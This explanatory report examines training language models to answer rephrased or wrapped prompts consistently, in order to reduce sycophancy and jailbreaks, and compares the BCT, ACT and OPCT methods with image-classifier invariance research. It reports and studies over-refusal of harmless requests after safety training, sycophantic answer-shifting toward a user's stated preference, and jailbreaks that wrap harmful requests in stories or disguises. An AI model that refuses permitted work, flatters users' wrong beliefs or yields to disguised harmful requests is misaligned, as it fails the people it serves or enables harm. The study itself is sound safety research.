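# Side effects of training language models to give the same answer to rephrased prompts

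## Rephrasings, invariance and the differences that matter

A language model, a program that replies to a text prompt, often answers the same request differently when it is worded differently. Developers therefore train models to respond alike when only the wording of a prompt changes, or when someone has surrounded the request with flattery, a leading question or a story. This often works, but the trained model may stop reacting to changes that matter, refuse harmless requests because of a word in them, or stay consistent only across the kinds of rewording used in training.

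In this report, a rephrasing is a changed version of a prompt that is meant to ask for the same thing. The writer may reword the prompt or add text to it. When text is added, the original request is the clean prompt, the added text is the wrapper, and the two together are the wrapped prompt. The weak point of this definition of a rephrasing is that it relies on the writer's intent, and a rephrasing can turn out to ask for something else.

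### Why developers want stable answers

A model that answers a factual question correctly will sometimes give a wrong answer instead if the user mentions in passing that they favour it. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model shifts its answer, without good reason, towards what the user seems to believe. A model may also refuse a plain request for dangerous instructions but supply much the same material when the user asks for it as realistic detail for a story. Researchers usually measure this failure by the attack success rate, the share of disguised harmful requests that a model fulfils.

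*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) treats sycophancy and jailbreaks as one problem. In both, the model responds well to the clean prompt and badly only when that prompt is wrapped in other text. Its reply to the clean prompt can therefore serve as the training target for the wrapped prompt, and nobody has to write a better reply by hand. Training a model to respond to a changed prompt as it responds to the original is called consistency training.

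OpenAI (2025) asks for this kind of stability in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The factual content of a reply should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and if Mike and Maria hand in the same proof of the Pythagorean theorem, they should get the same score. The rule behind the proof example calls for "considering relevant context and ignoring irrelevant details". A student's name is irrelevant to grading a proof, as a customer's age is to most questions, but the Model Spec makes an exception for services with an age limit, where age determines whether the customer is eligible.

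How often rewording a question changes a model's answer depends on the model and the kind of rewording. *PSF-Med* (2026) measured this in medical vision-language models, which answer questions about images such as X-rays. Synonym swaps changed the answer least often. Rewordings that kept the meaning but switched between referring to a finding's presence and referring to its absence changed the answer 25–35% of the time.

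In mathematics, *Beyond Compression* (2026) gave models three paraphrases of each problem and sixteen attempts at each paraphrase. It used a lenient standard, counting a paraphrase as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. Before post-training (the further training that follows a model's first pass over raw text), the small open model Qwen3-4B failed on at least one paraphrase of 51% of the problems it could solve in some other wording. After post-training, the figure was 6%. For another model, DSMath-7B, it fell from 77% to 54% after fine-tuning on examples and was 56% after a further round of reinforcement learning. Post-training therefore does not reliably make models consistent across paraphrases. Qwen3-4B also became much better at the problems, solving at least one wording of 89% of them after post-training, up from 53%, and this improvement probably explains some of its added consistency.

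### Invariance and equivariance

Write f for the model, x for a prompt and g for some way of changing a prompt. The model is invariant under g if, for every x,

f(g(x)) = f(x)

That is, it gives the same output when the input changes in that way. "Same" has to mean the same in the respect that matters, since two replies can give the same answer in different words. The notation is also a slight simplification, because models usually draw their replies at random, so in practice researchers compare samples or probabilities.

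Often the right response to a changed input is a matching change in the output. A model is equivariant under g if

f(g(x)) = g′(f(x))

where g′ is the change that ought to follow in the output. "Is there a fracture?" and "Is a fracture absent?" concern the same fact about the same X-ray, but a model that answers yes to one must answer no to the other. Here g turns the question round and g′ swaps yes and no. *PSF-Med* left such pairs out of its count for exactly this reason. Invariance is the special case in which g′ does nothing.

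Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that urges developers to train language models for self-consistency, cover both cases with one formula. Take two prompts and the model's two replies. Let R be a relation that may hold between the prompts, and S a relation that may hold between the replies. The consistency function is

φ = 1[R → S] − 1

The term 1[R → S] is 0 if R holds for the pair but S does not, and 1 otherwise. So φ is 0 for a consistent pair and −1 for an inconsistent one, and training is meant to raise its average. For paraphrases, R is "the prompts mean the same" and S is "the replies are equivalent". For sycophancy, R adds the condition that the prompts differ in the preference the user reveals. For factual coherence, R can be "the prompts contradict each other" and S can be "the replies contradict each other".

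An if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false. So if R is "the prompts mean the same", φ is 0 for every pair that differs in meaning, whatever the model replies, and the paraphrase objective doesn't reward the model for telling different requests apart. Rewarding that requires a second relation, which the framework allows. Pres and colleagues describe rules under which behaviour stays constant within a class of requests and changes between classes, as when a model should help with one class and refuse another.

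Someone also has to decide when R holds. Pres and colleagues suggest using a purpose-built checker or another language model as a judge. If the judge wrongly labels two prompts as equivalent, training penalises the model for correctly distinguishing them.

### Four possible outcomes

Two questions sort any pair of prompts. Did the right answer change? Did the model's answer change?

Changing "Can" to "May" in the prompt "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" doesn't change the correct answer, but changing "warfarin" to "vitamin D" does. Warfarin slows blood clotting, and the UK National Health Service page *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements* advises against combining it with ibuprofen unless a doctor has said it is OK, because ibuprofen raises the chance of bleeding. For ibuprofen and vitamin D, the Drugs.com page *Drug Interactions between IBU and Vitamin D3* lists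 no interactions, with the usual warning that some may still exist.

| | The model's answer stays the same | The model's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer stays the same ("Can" becomes "May") | Correct invariance: "not unless your doctor agrees" both times | Undue sensitivity: "not unless your doctor agrees" to one wording, "yes, go ahead" to the other |
| The right answer changes ("warfarin" becomes "vitamin D") | Excessive invariance: "not unless your doctor agrees" both times | Correct sensitivity: a warning about warfarin, "no known interaction" for vitamin D |

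A model is unduly sensitive when it changes its output even though the right output stayed the same. It is excessively invariant when it gives the same output even though the edit changed the right one. The size of an edit is a poor guide to which row it belongs in. Both edits above replace a single term, while "I'm on warfarin and my knee hurts, is ibuprofen all right?" shares few words with the original question but calls for the same advice.

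The term excessive invariance comes from image recognition. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) found that networks were too sensitive to changes that were irrelevant to the task and too invariant to relevant ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defined both errors in terms of a small change to an image that the classifier labels correctly. In a sensitivity error, the classifier's label changes although the label a person would give stays the same. In an invariance error, the classifier's label stays the same although the label a person would give changes.

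The condition that the classifier starts out right matters because a consistent model can still be dangerous, as it would be if it told the warfarin patient to go ahead however the question was worded. Training for consistency can also strengthen such a fault. Pres and colleagues themselves note that it has amplified sycophancy in model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known fault to study it.

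### The model that always gives the same answer

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general loss, the quantity that consistency training tries to make small, as

L = E[ d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) ) ]

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting or processing the prompt x, such as two wordings. The term f stands for whatever the developer compares, either the model's outputs or its internal states, and d is a distance between the two results. E means the average over prompts and versions, and the formula does not include a correct answer.

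A distance is never negative, and the distance from a thing to itself is zero, so a model that gives one fixed reply to every prompt reaches L = 0, the lowest possible value. A model that understands every prompt perfectly also reaches L = 0, so we can't use the loss to tell the two models apart.

This has happened in practice. Early experiments for *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) used only a consistency loss, in the hope that agreement between paraphrases would move the model towards correct answers. After one pass through the training data, the model answered "Yes" to every question, whatever the image showed. The researchers fixed this by adding a second loss that penalised wrong answers, so the model could no longer minimise its total loss by giving the same arbitrary answer every time. Pres and colleagues recommend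 more generally that developers either train for consistency jointly with an ordinary objective or limit how far the model may drift from its starting point. Their example of a degenerate result is a model so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They also mention briefly that consistency may do harm where context should affect the answer.

The leading methods have this kind of anchor built in, because they all train the model towards its own earlier behaviour on clean prompts. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) fine-tunes the model to give its clean-prompt response to the wrapped prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT) makes its internal activations on the two prompts match. On-policy consistency training (OPCT) scores the model's responses to the wrapped prompt by their likelihood under a frozen copy of the model given the clean prompt. If the clean prompts are varied,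 a model that always gives the same reply will miss most of the targets. But the anchor is weak when the training set is narrow. If every clean prompt is a harmful request that the model already refuses, every target is a refusal, and a model that refuses everything fits them all. Similarly, if every wrapper in the set is one the model should ignore, training doesn't penalise the model for ignoring wrappers that matter.

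A consistency score can be badly misleading on its own, as a hypothetical test shows. The test has 100 pairs of prompts that mean the same and 100 pairs that differ in meaning and need different answers. "Consistency" is the share of same-meaning pairs that get matching replies, and "discrimination" is the share of different-meaning pairs that get differing replies.

| Model | Consistency | Discrimination |
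|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% |
| Answers yes or no at random | about 50% | about 50% |
| Never gives the same answer twice | 0% | 100% |
| Answers every prompt correctly | 100% | 100% |

The refusing model also has an attack success rate of 0%, the best possible score. In the first three rows, the consistency and discrimination scores add up to 100 because each model's replies match at the same rate on both kinds of pair. If that rate is m%, the model scores m on consistency and 100 − m on discrimination. Only a total above 100 is evidence that the replies depend on what the prompts mean.

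Pooling the pairs into one figure is worse still, because the score then depends on the mix of pairs. The refusing model gets 100 of the 200 pairs right, or 50%. With 180 same-meaning pairs and 20 different-meaning ones, the same useless model would score 90%. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, call the desired behavior differential sensitivity, meaning that a model gives steady answers under harmless edits but changes its answer (or refuses) when an edit changes the task.

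### Three suspected side effects

Excessive invariance is a side effect in which a model trained to ignore certain changes to a prompt also ignores them when they change the right answer. A refusal trigger is a harmless word, phrase or topic that a model has learned to answer with a refusal. The main suspected cause is refusal training, which is fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals. Another concern is that the model answers consistently only across rewordings like those in its training data.

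A single reply rarely shows whether a model is excessively invariant or unduly sensitive. Suppose a model refuses the question "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. This is over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request, and the question is a pseudo-harmful request, a harmless one worded like a harmful one. Compared with the model's refusal to help with killing someone, this refusal looks like excessive invariance, because the model responds in the same way to two requests that need different responses. But if the model answers "How do I stop a Python process?", the same refusal looks like undue sensitivity, because the response changed although the meaning did not. The comparison with "stop" tests whether the word "kill" triggers the refusal. If the model refuses both versions, the cause is something broader than that word, perhaps a drift towards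 refusing everything.

Testers can check for excessive invariance more cleanly with questions where refusal plays no part. They keep the sentence fixed and change the one fact that decides the answer, as with warfarin and vitamin D. To check for narrow stability, they need two sets of same-meaning pairs, one with the kinds of rewording used in training and one with kinds that the developers held back. High consistency on the first set and low consistency on the second indicate narrow stability. A model can have both faults at once if it ignores a familiar wrapper that should change its answer and also changes its answer because of an unfamiliar wrapper that doesn't matter.

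Each comparison also needs two baselines. One is the same model before the training, because a fault that was already there is not a side effect. The other is the same prompt sent twice, because a model that samples its replies will sometimes answer it differently each time.

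## How consistency training works and what it costs in refusals

Consistency training began as a way to train classifiers when labelled examples were scarce. In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) worked on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. Reviews are easy to collect, but someone has to label them, so they added two losses together. One penalised wrong predictions on a few labelled reviews. The other penalised different predictions for an unlabelled review and a paraphrase of it, made by translating the review from English into French and back. With 20 labelled reviews, the model reached an error rate of 4.20%, lower than that of the best earlier model, which had been trained on 25,000.

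The method requires the paraphrase to have the same label as the original, as Xie and colleagues state. They also adapted the changes to the task. For topic classification, where a few keywords can determine the topic, they tried replacing only the uninformative words.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to chat models, without the labels, in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. Their method, the first version of BCT, was meant to stop GPT-3.5-Turbo from writing step-by-step reasoning that led to whichever answer the user had hinted at. They had the model reason through plain multiple-choice questions. Then they added a remark to each question favouring a randomly chosen option, which was sometimes the correct one, and fine-tuned the model to give its original reasoning anyway.

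The measure was how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the prompt pushed it toward that option. When the prompt suggested a wrong answer, the figure fell from 23 percentage points to 3 on question sets the model had not trained on. For eight other kinds of misleading cue absent from the training data, the average fell from 43 to 27. Further training on the model's own answers to plain questions lowered these figures only to 16 and 38, so most of the improvement came from the pairing.

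Chua and colleagues also looked for side effects. They worried that the model might learn to ignore instructions, so half of their training examples were ordinary instructions with the model's own replies. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of instruction-following, was 8.35 before training and 8.41 after. When the training left out the ordinary instructions, the score was 8.25. On tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistakes, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, which is a small early sign of excessive invariance. The model's answers also varied slightly more across plain paraphrases of a question than they had before training.

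### What each method minimises

All three methods start from a clean prompt c and a wrapped prompt w. The model's weights before training are θ₀, and its current weights are θ. The model writes its reply y one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and y_t is the token at position t. The current model gives y_t the probability p_θ(y_t | w, y_<t) after reading the wrapped prompt and the reply so far, y_<t.

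In BCT, the untrained model first writes a reply y to the clean prompt. The developer then puts the wrapped prompt in place of the clean one and minimises

L_BCT = − Σ_t log p_θ(y_t | w, y_<t)

The sum runs over the tokens of the reply. Suppose the clean prompt is "What is 2 + 2?", the wrapper is a remark that a maths expert usually answers 5, and the target is "4". This example comes from a post by Irpan, Turner and colleagues. If the model gives "4" a probability of 0.4 after reading the wrapped prompt, the loss is −log 0.4, or about 0.92, and it approaches zero as that probability approaches 1. Any change that makes the target text more likely lowers the loss. The model might stop using the remark, or learn that certain remarks go with certain replies.

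Implementations differ in their training target. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, the BCT loss compares the model's full next-token probability distributions at positions where the endings of the two prompts overlap. The model then learns to match how likely each possible token was after the clean prompt, rather than to copy a single sampled reply.

ACT works on the numbers inside the model. A transformer, the kind of network used here, passes every token through a stack of layers and holds a list of numbers for that token after each layer. These are its activations. Write h_θ,t,l(w) for the activations at token t and layer l when the current model reads the wrapped prompt. The loss is

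L_ACT = mean over t and l of ‖ h_θ,t,l(w) − h_θ₀,t,l(c) ‖²

The squared double bars mean subtracting one list from the other, squaring each difference and adding up the results. ACT uses no reply, and its target activations come from the model before this training and stay fixed. The index t covers only the tokens at the end of the prompt that the clean and wrapped versions share, because training on all positions made the model behave erratically in early experiments.

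A model can lower this loss by letting less information from the wrapper reach the shared tokens. It may still attend to the wrapper while writing its reply, since the loss doesn't cover the reply. Before any training, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying clean activations into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed wrapped questions. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. They attributed the remaining 14% to factual errors or to the model attending to the wrapper while replying.

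OPCT reverses the direction of BCT. The current model writes a reply y to the wrapped prompt. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the clean prompt followed by that same reply, and the developer compares the two probabilities of each token:

δ_t = log p_θ(y_t | w, y_<t) − log p_θ₀(y_t | c, y_<t)

A large positive δ_t means that the model wrote something its frozen copy would be unlikely to write. In the arithmetic example, say the current model answers "5" with probability 0.6 and "4" with probability 0.4, while the frozen copy gives them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99. Then δ is about 4.1 when the model writes "5" and about −0.9 when it writes "4", and the average over its replies is about 2.1. The total, averaged in this way, is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. The model lowers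 it by no longer writing replies that the frozen copy would be unlikely to write.

"On-policy" means training on text that the model currently produces. A BCT model only practises continuing good replies, while an OPCT model also gets corrections on its own bad openings. OPCT takes more computing time because the developer has to generate new replies at every step.

### Results on sycophancy

For their sycophancy experiments, Irpan and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in which the user always states a preference for a wrong option. They tested the trained models on MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions on many subjects, with and without this stated preference.

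| Model | Avoided the suggestion: untrained | BCT | ACT | Accuracy on plain questions: untrained | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

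On the four Gemma models, both methods made a clear difference with little or no loss of accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the largest commercial model in the set, was already fairly resistant and gained less. When the developers trained it on replies by the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, its accuracy on plain questions dropped from 90.3% to 66.4%, which shows why they wanted the model's own replies as targets.

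Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) later got a different result in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They trained five open models, including Gemma 3 4B and 27B, and tested them on sycophancy questions held back from training. On average, ACT removed about 96% of the effect of the user's suggestion, and BCT removed about 22%. They trained small add-on sets of weights, while Irpan and colleagues changed the weights of the attention blocks, the parts of the network that move information between tokens. How well BCT works therefore seems to depend a good deal on how it is set up.

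### The trade on Gemini 2.5 Flash

The jailbreak experiments paired harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test collection, with several disguised versions of each. Irpan and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the model, before consistency training, refused the original request but fulfilled the disguised version. This left between 830 and 1,330 pairs per model, and they trained each model on its pairs for a single pass.

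They then measured the attack success rate on two other collections, ClearHarm and WildguardTest, using some disguises from training and some new ones. To see whether the models had become too cautious, they used XSTest, whose harmless questions contain alarming words, and harmless requests from WildJailbreak written to resemble disguised harmful ones. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were as follows.

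| Training | ClearHarm attack success | WildguardTest attack success | XSTest requests answered | WildJailbreak harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Preference training | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Older model's replies | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

BCT nearly eliminated successful attacks on ClearHarm, but it also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless WildJailbreak requests from about one in fifty to more than one in four. Preference training, which teaches the model to prefer its reply to the clean prompt over its reply to the wrapped prompt, raised that rate even more. Fine-tuning on refusals from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash raised it less but gave less protection against attacks. Over-refusal therefore also occurs with methods other than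 BCT, and using the model's own replies doesn't prevent it.

The two tests of harmless requests are small. XSTest contributed 86 prompts and WildJailbreak 105, so the losses under BCT amount to about 10 and 26 prompts. The 95% confidence intervals for XSTest overlap (82.6–95.3% before training, 68.6–86.0% after), which makes that drop uncertain. The intervals for WildJailbreak do not overlap (95.2–100% before, 64.4–81.7% after).

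Gemini 2.5 Flash itself judged which replies counted as refusals. When Irpan and colleagues labelled 104 of the replies by hand, they agreed with the judge 79% of the time. They had picked hard cases, prompts on which the judge had rated two similar models differently, so its overall accuracy was probably higher. But such cases decide a close comparison between two methods. A drop of 26 prompts is too large to blame on the judge alone, whereas the difference between BCT and ACT on XSTest, about three prompts, could easily be noise.

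The judge checked only whether the model refused, not how good its answers were. Gemini may have become less capable as well as more likely to refuse. After jailbreak training with BCT, it scored 85.4% on MMLU, compared with 90.3% for the untrained model in the sycophancy experiments. The two Gemma 3 models showed no such drop.

The Gemma models did better throughout, which shows that strong protection does not have to cause heavy over-refusal. On Gemma 2 27B, BCT cut ClearHarm attack success from 71.3% to 3.5%, about as low as on Gemini, while the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests the model answered fell from 93.3% to 90.5%. Across the four Gemma models, that share fell by 3 to 8 percentage points.

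Irpan and colleagues give two reasons why the Gemini result may look worse than it needs to. First, they mixed no harmless requests into the training data, because they wanted to compare the methods in isolation. Developers normally include requests that look harmful but deserve an answer, and the researchers expect that doing so would deal with the over-refusals, though they did not test it. Second, they picked one training run per method by a combined safety and helpfulness score on separate validation data. Some other BCT settings reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less. Both explanations are reasonable, but only the first suggests a way to avoid trading helpfulness for safety.

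ACT had milder effects than BCT. On Gemini, more than half of the ClearHarm attacks still succeeded after ACT, but it hardly affected responses to the harmless WildJailbreak requests. On the Gemma models, it caused almost no extra refusals on either test of harmless requests, and for Gemma 2 27B it still cut ClearHarm attack success from 71.3% to 13.5%. Irpan and colleagues speculate that ACT teaches the model to detect unsafe prompts with few false alarms but many misses. Combining ACT and BCT on Gemini gave almost the same result as BCT alone, possibly because the BCT loss dominated. In their post, they recommend BCT overall because it simplifies training.

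BCT has not always reduced attack success. Gautam and colleagues found that average attack success on ClearHarm was 35% before training and 36% after. For Gemma 3 27B it rose from 49% to 51%, whereas Irpan and colleagues had seen it fall from 76.4% to 11.0%. The difference may be partly because Gautam and colleagues drew their training requests from a different collection, and their filter left only 65 to 175 requests per model.

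### Two lessons that lower the same loss

Irpan and colleagues warn that their models might generalise wrongly by "ignoring too much information", and say that their tests were not exhaustive. They describe the damage to instruction-following as small, which fits the Gemma results better than the Gemini results. Ignoring too much can't fully explain the Gemini results, because a model that simply ignored wrappers should still answer the harmless requests inside them.

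The way the researchers built the training data suggests another one, though this is an inference that they did not test directly.

The filter was useful because if the model had fulfilled any of the harmful clean prompts, BCT would have trained it to fulfil the wrapped versions too. But it also left only refusals as targets, which is the narrow kind of training set mentioned earlier. A model can reach a low loss on such a set by learning to ignore the wrapper and refuse harmful requests. It can do equally well by learning to refuse whenever the wrapper is present, whatever the request.

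| Prompt | If the model ignores the wrapper | If the wrapper triggers a refusal | Used as a training input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in a wrapper | Refuses | Refuses | Yes |
| Harmless request in a wrapper | Answers | Refuses | No |
| Harmless request alone | Answers | Answers | No |

The training data contained no harmless requests inside wrappers, so the model could learn either to refuse harmful requests or to refuse whenever it sees a wrapper. Both behaviors give the same loss, however many harmful pairs the developer adds. Even one harmless pair would separate them, because its target would be an answer, and a model that refuses every wrapped request would incur a high loss on it.

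The WildJailbreak result is what one would expect if Gemini had partly learned to refuse because of the wrapper. The untrained model answered 98.1% of those requests, so their style was not a reason to refuse before training, but it became one afterwards. The XSTest result is harder to explain because those questions have no wrapper, so neither lesson would cause a fall. If the drop there is real, Gemini also became more inclined to refuse in general, which would lower the loss too. A tester could tell these changes apart by sending each harmless request with and without its wrapper, before and after training.

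The smaller declines on the Gemma models suggest that the argument has limits. These models were trained on pairs that passed through the same filter, yet they still answered most harmless requests. The training loss is compatible with both lessons, so something else, such as the starting model or the learning rate, must influence which one a model learns.

The sycophancy pairs don't have this weakness, because their targets vary from question to question. ACT may avoid it partly for a similar reason, since its targets are activations, which differ between requests even if the model refuses them all. A model that only learned to treat every wrapped prompt as something to refuse would fail to match much of that variation. But ACT also changed Gemini's behaviour less than BCT did, which would itself make the side effects weaker.

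### On-policy training and its costs

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) introduced OPCT in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning on fixed replies leads a model to memorise surface features of its training data, so that it handles new inputs badly and loses other abilities. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) similarly blame fixed training replies for the loss of reasoning ability that often follows safety training.

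The sycophancy results support OPCT. Han and colleagues tested three models on 6,000 multiple-choice prompts in which the user favours a wrong answer. The untrained models chose that answer 15.4% of the time on average. The rate fell to 11.2% after BCT, which fine-tunes the model on fixed replies to clean prompts, and to 8.1% after OPCT. OPCT did better than BCT on all three models, and accuracy on plain questions barely changed. BCT also lowered the scores of one model, gpt-oss-20b, by 15 to 35 percentage points on general ability tests, whereas OPCT lowered them by about 7 at most.

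For jailbreaks, the training data consisted of 100 harmful requests and their disguised versions. Both methods brought attack success close to zero on a fixed set of attacks. The harder test used an adaptive attacker, a separate model trained to find weaknesses in each defended model.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for how well BCT held up. The abstract puts the average defence rate at 87%, while the results section gives the attacker a 5% success rate on the test requests, which would mean a defence rate of 95%. In the appendix, which lists each model separately, the attacker succeeded against BCT on 16.9% of 83 test requests for Qwen3-4B, 12.0% for Qwen3-8B and none for gpt-oss-20b. That averages 9.6%, or a defence rate of about 90%. Against OPCT, the attacker succeeded on 0%, 1.2% and 0% for the same models. OPCT does better in every version, and the appendix figures are the most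 useful because they show which models account for the difference.

However, gpt-oss-20b's perfect score under BCT means little, as its results on other tasks show. GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions, MATH-500 contains mathematics problems, and IFEval checks whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Model | Jailbreak training | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
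| Qwen3-4B | None | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| | BCT | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| | OPCT | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| | BCT | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| | OPCT | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| | BCT | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| | OPCT | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

After BCT, gpt-oss-20b scored 3.5% on GPQA. The questions have four options, so this is far worse than guessing and implies that the model usually failed to give a valid answer. Han and colleagues report that BCT made this model refuse far more harmless requests than OPCT did. The model resisted every attack in much the same way as the one in the previous section that refuses everything.

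BCT left Qwen3-4B's science and mathematics scores almost intact but nearly halved its score for following instructions. Irpan and colleagues expected damage in this area if a model learned to ignore too much of its prompt. The scores alone can't confirm that explanation, since a model that refuses an instruction also fails to follow it.

OPCT also had side effects. Qwen3-8B lost more than 20 percentage points on MATH-500 and 19 on GPQA-Diamond, and all three models became worse at following instructions. The phrase "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title describes the sycophancy results better than these results.

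The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to BCT. In the jailbreak experiments, Han and colleagues ran BCT for five to nine passes over the training data, with a learning rate ten times that of OPCT, while Irpan and colleagues ran it for one pass. Repeating a small set of refusals that many times at a high learning rate could by itself do a lot of damage to the models' abilities, and a milder BCT run might have preserved more of them.

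The main figures on over-refusal under OPCT come from a different task, in which Han and colleagues trained models to mention safety facts without a reminder, for example that toddlers can choke on whole cherry tomatoes. During training, only the frozen copy is given the fact. Han and colleagues then asked the models harmless questions on related topics and scored how reliably they answered, from 0 to 1. Two of the three models trained with OPCT scored at least as well as before, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.89 to 0.81.

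This test is lenient because it counts only a one-sentence refusal as a failure. It also doesn't put the harmless questions inside jailbreak wrappers, so it would miss a model that refuses them only when they are wrapped. OPCT's jailbreak training, like BCT's, doesn't penalise that behaviour. All 100 of its clean prompts were harmful requests, for which the frozen copy gives a refusal high probability, so a model that refuses whenever it recognises a wrapper would score well under this loss too.

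## Too much invariance in image classifiers

Image classifiers provide the clearest evidence that training for invariance can make a model miss real differences. Most of this evidence dates from 2018 to 2022. Images suit these tests because pixels are numbers, so a researcher can measure how far an altered picture is from the original and state exactly which changes the network was trained to ignore.

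### Adversarial training and its size limit

Small, carefully chosen changes to the pixels can make an ordinary classifier mislabel a picture that looks unchanged to a person. Adversarial training turns such changes into training examples. For each image x with label y, the developer searches for the change δ that raises the loss most, then trains the network to give the label y to the altered image x + δ as well. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the aim as finding the weights θ that minimise

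E[ max L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss on one image, the maximum is over all allowed changes, and E is the average over the training data. ε (epsilon) limits the size of the change. Under the most common measure, no pixel may change by more than ε on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. All the images within that limit form the ε-ball around x. Bartoldson and colleagues set ε to 8/255, about 3% of the scale, for small colour photographs. Researchers working on handwritten digits have used values as high as 0.4.

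The limit on perturbation size is a substitute for checking that the true label stays the same, which is hard to do automatically. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) includes this condition in its definition of an adversarial perturbation, so a change that turns a 3 into a 5 does not qualify. The training loss omits the condition and penalizes any prediction other than the original label y for every input within the limit.

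### When the ball contains another class

Suppose a classifier f labels x correctly as y and gives the same label to every input within ε of x. Suppose also that some input x′ within ε of x has a different true label, y′. Then

f(x′) = f(x) = y ≠ y′

so the classifier is wrong at x′. The argument assumes nothing about how f works, which means that a larger network or more training can't get round it.

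Suppose a classifier sorts shades of grey from 0 (black) to 1 (white). People call shades up to 0.5 dark and shades above 0.5 light. The training data has only two examples, a dark one at 0.3 and a light one at 0.9.

| ε | Must answer "dark" | Must answer "light" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.8 to 1 | Possible, and no forced errors |
| 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.55 | 0.65 to 1 | Possible, but wrong from just above 0.5 to 0.55 |
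| 0.35 | 0 to 0.65 | 0.55 to 1 | Impossible, because the ranges overlap |

The classifier in the middle row is the dangerous one because it looks perfect on both accuracy and robustness. It gets both training examples right, and no change within ε alters its answers. The data has no examples between 0.3 and 0.9 that would expose its mistake.

A smaller ε avoids the error but gives less protection. The shades 0.05 and 0.3 are both dark and differ by 0.25, but the light shade 0.52 differs from 0.3 by only 0.22. Any ε large enough to cover 0.05 therefore also covers 0.52. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance misaligned when an input of another class can be closer than one of the same class. They also show this with a photograph of a goldfinch, where replacing the bird with a pineapple changed the pixels by the same total distance as random noise that people can't see. A network that gives the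 same label after every change of that size must therefore label the pineapple as a goldfinch.

They also prove that finding a perfectly aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance, someone could classify every input correctly by keeping one labelled example of each class and giving each new input the label of the closest example.

### Invariance that nobody trained for

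Ordinary training also produces excessive invariance, which complicates the comparison. In a 2018 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards. It turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image contains and uses only a few of them, one per class, to choose the label. They combined the class numbers from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also found this fault in a standard network, ResNet-152, by searching for such images.

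Their explanation starts from cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which is −log of the probability given to the correct label. The loss falls as the class numbers predict the label better. Once a few features predict it well, using the others can lower the loss only a little, even if they also show what the object is. In the network trained on handwritten digits, a second classifier given only the unused numbers was more accurate than the network's own output.

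To test this account, Jacobsen and colleagues added one pixel to each training digit, whose position indicated the label. Networks trained with cross-entropy made no errors on such digits. When the pixel was missing, a standard network mislabelled 73.8% of the digits and the reversible one 57.1%, although the digits were still legible. The researchers then added a loss that penalised the reversible network if the label could be predicted from its unused numbers, and its error rate fell to 34.7%.

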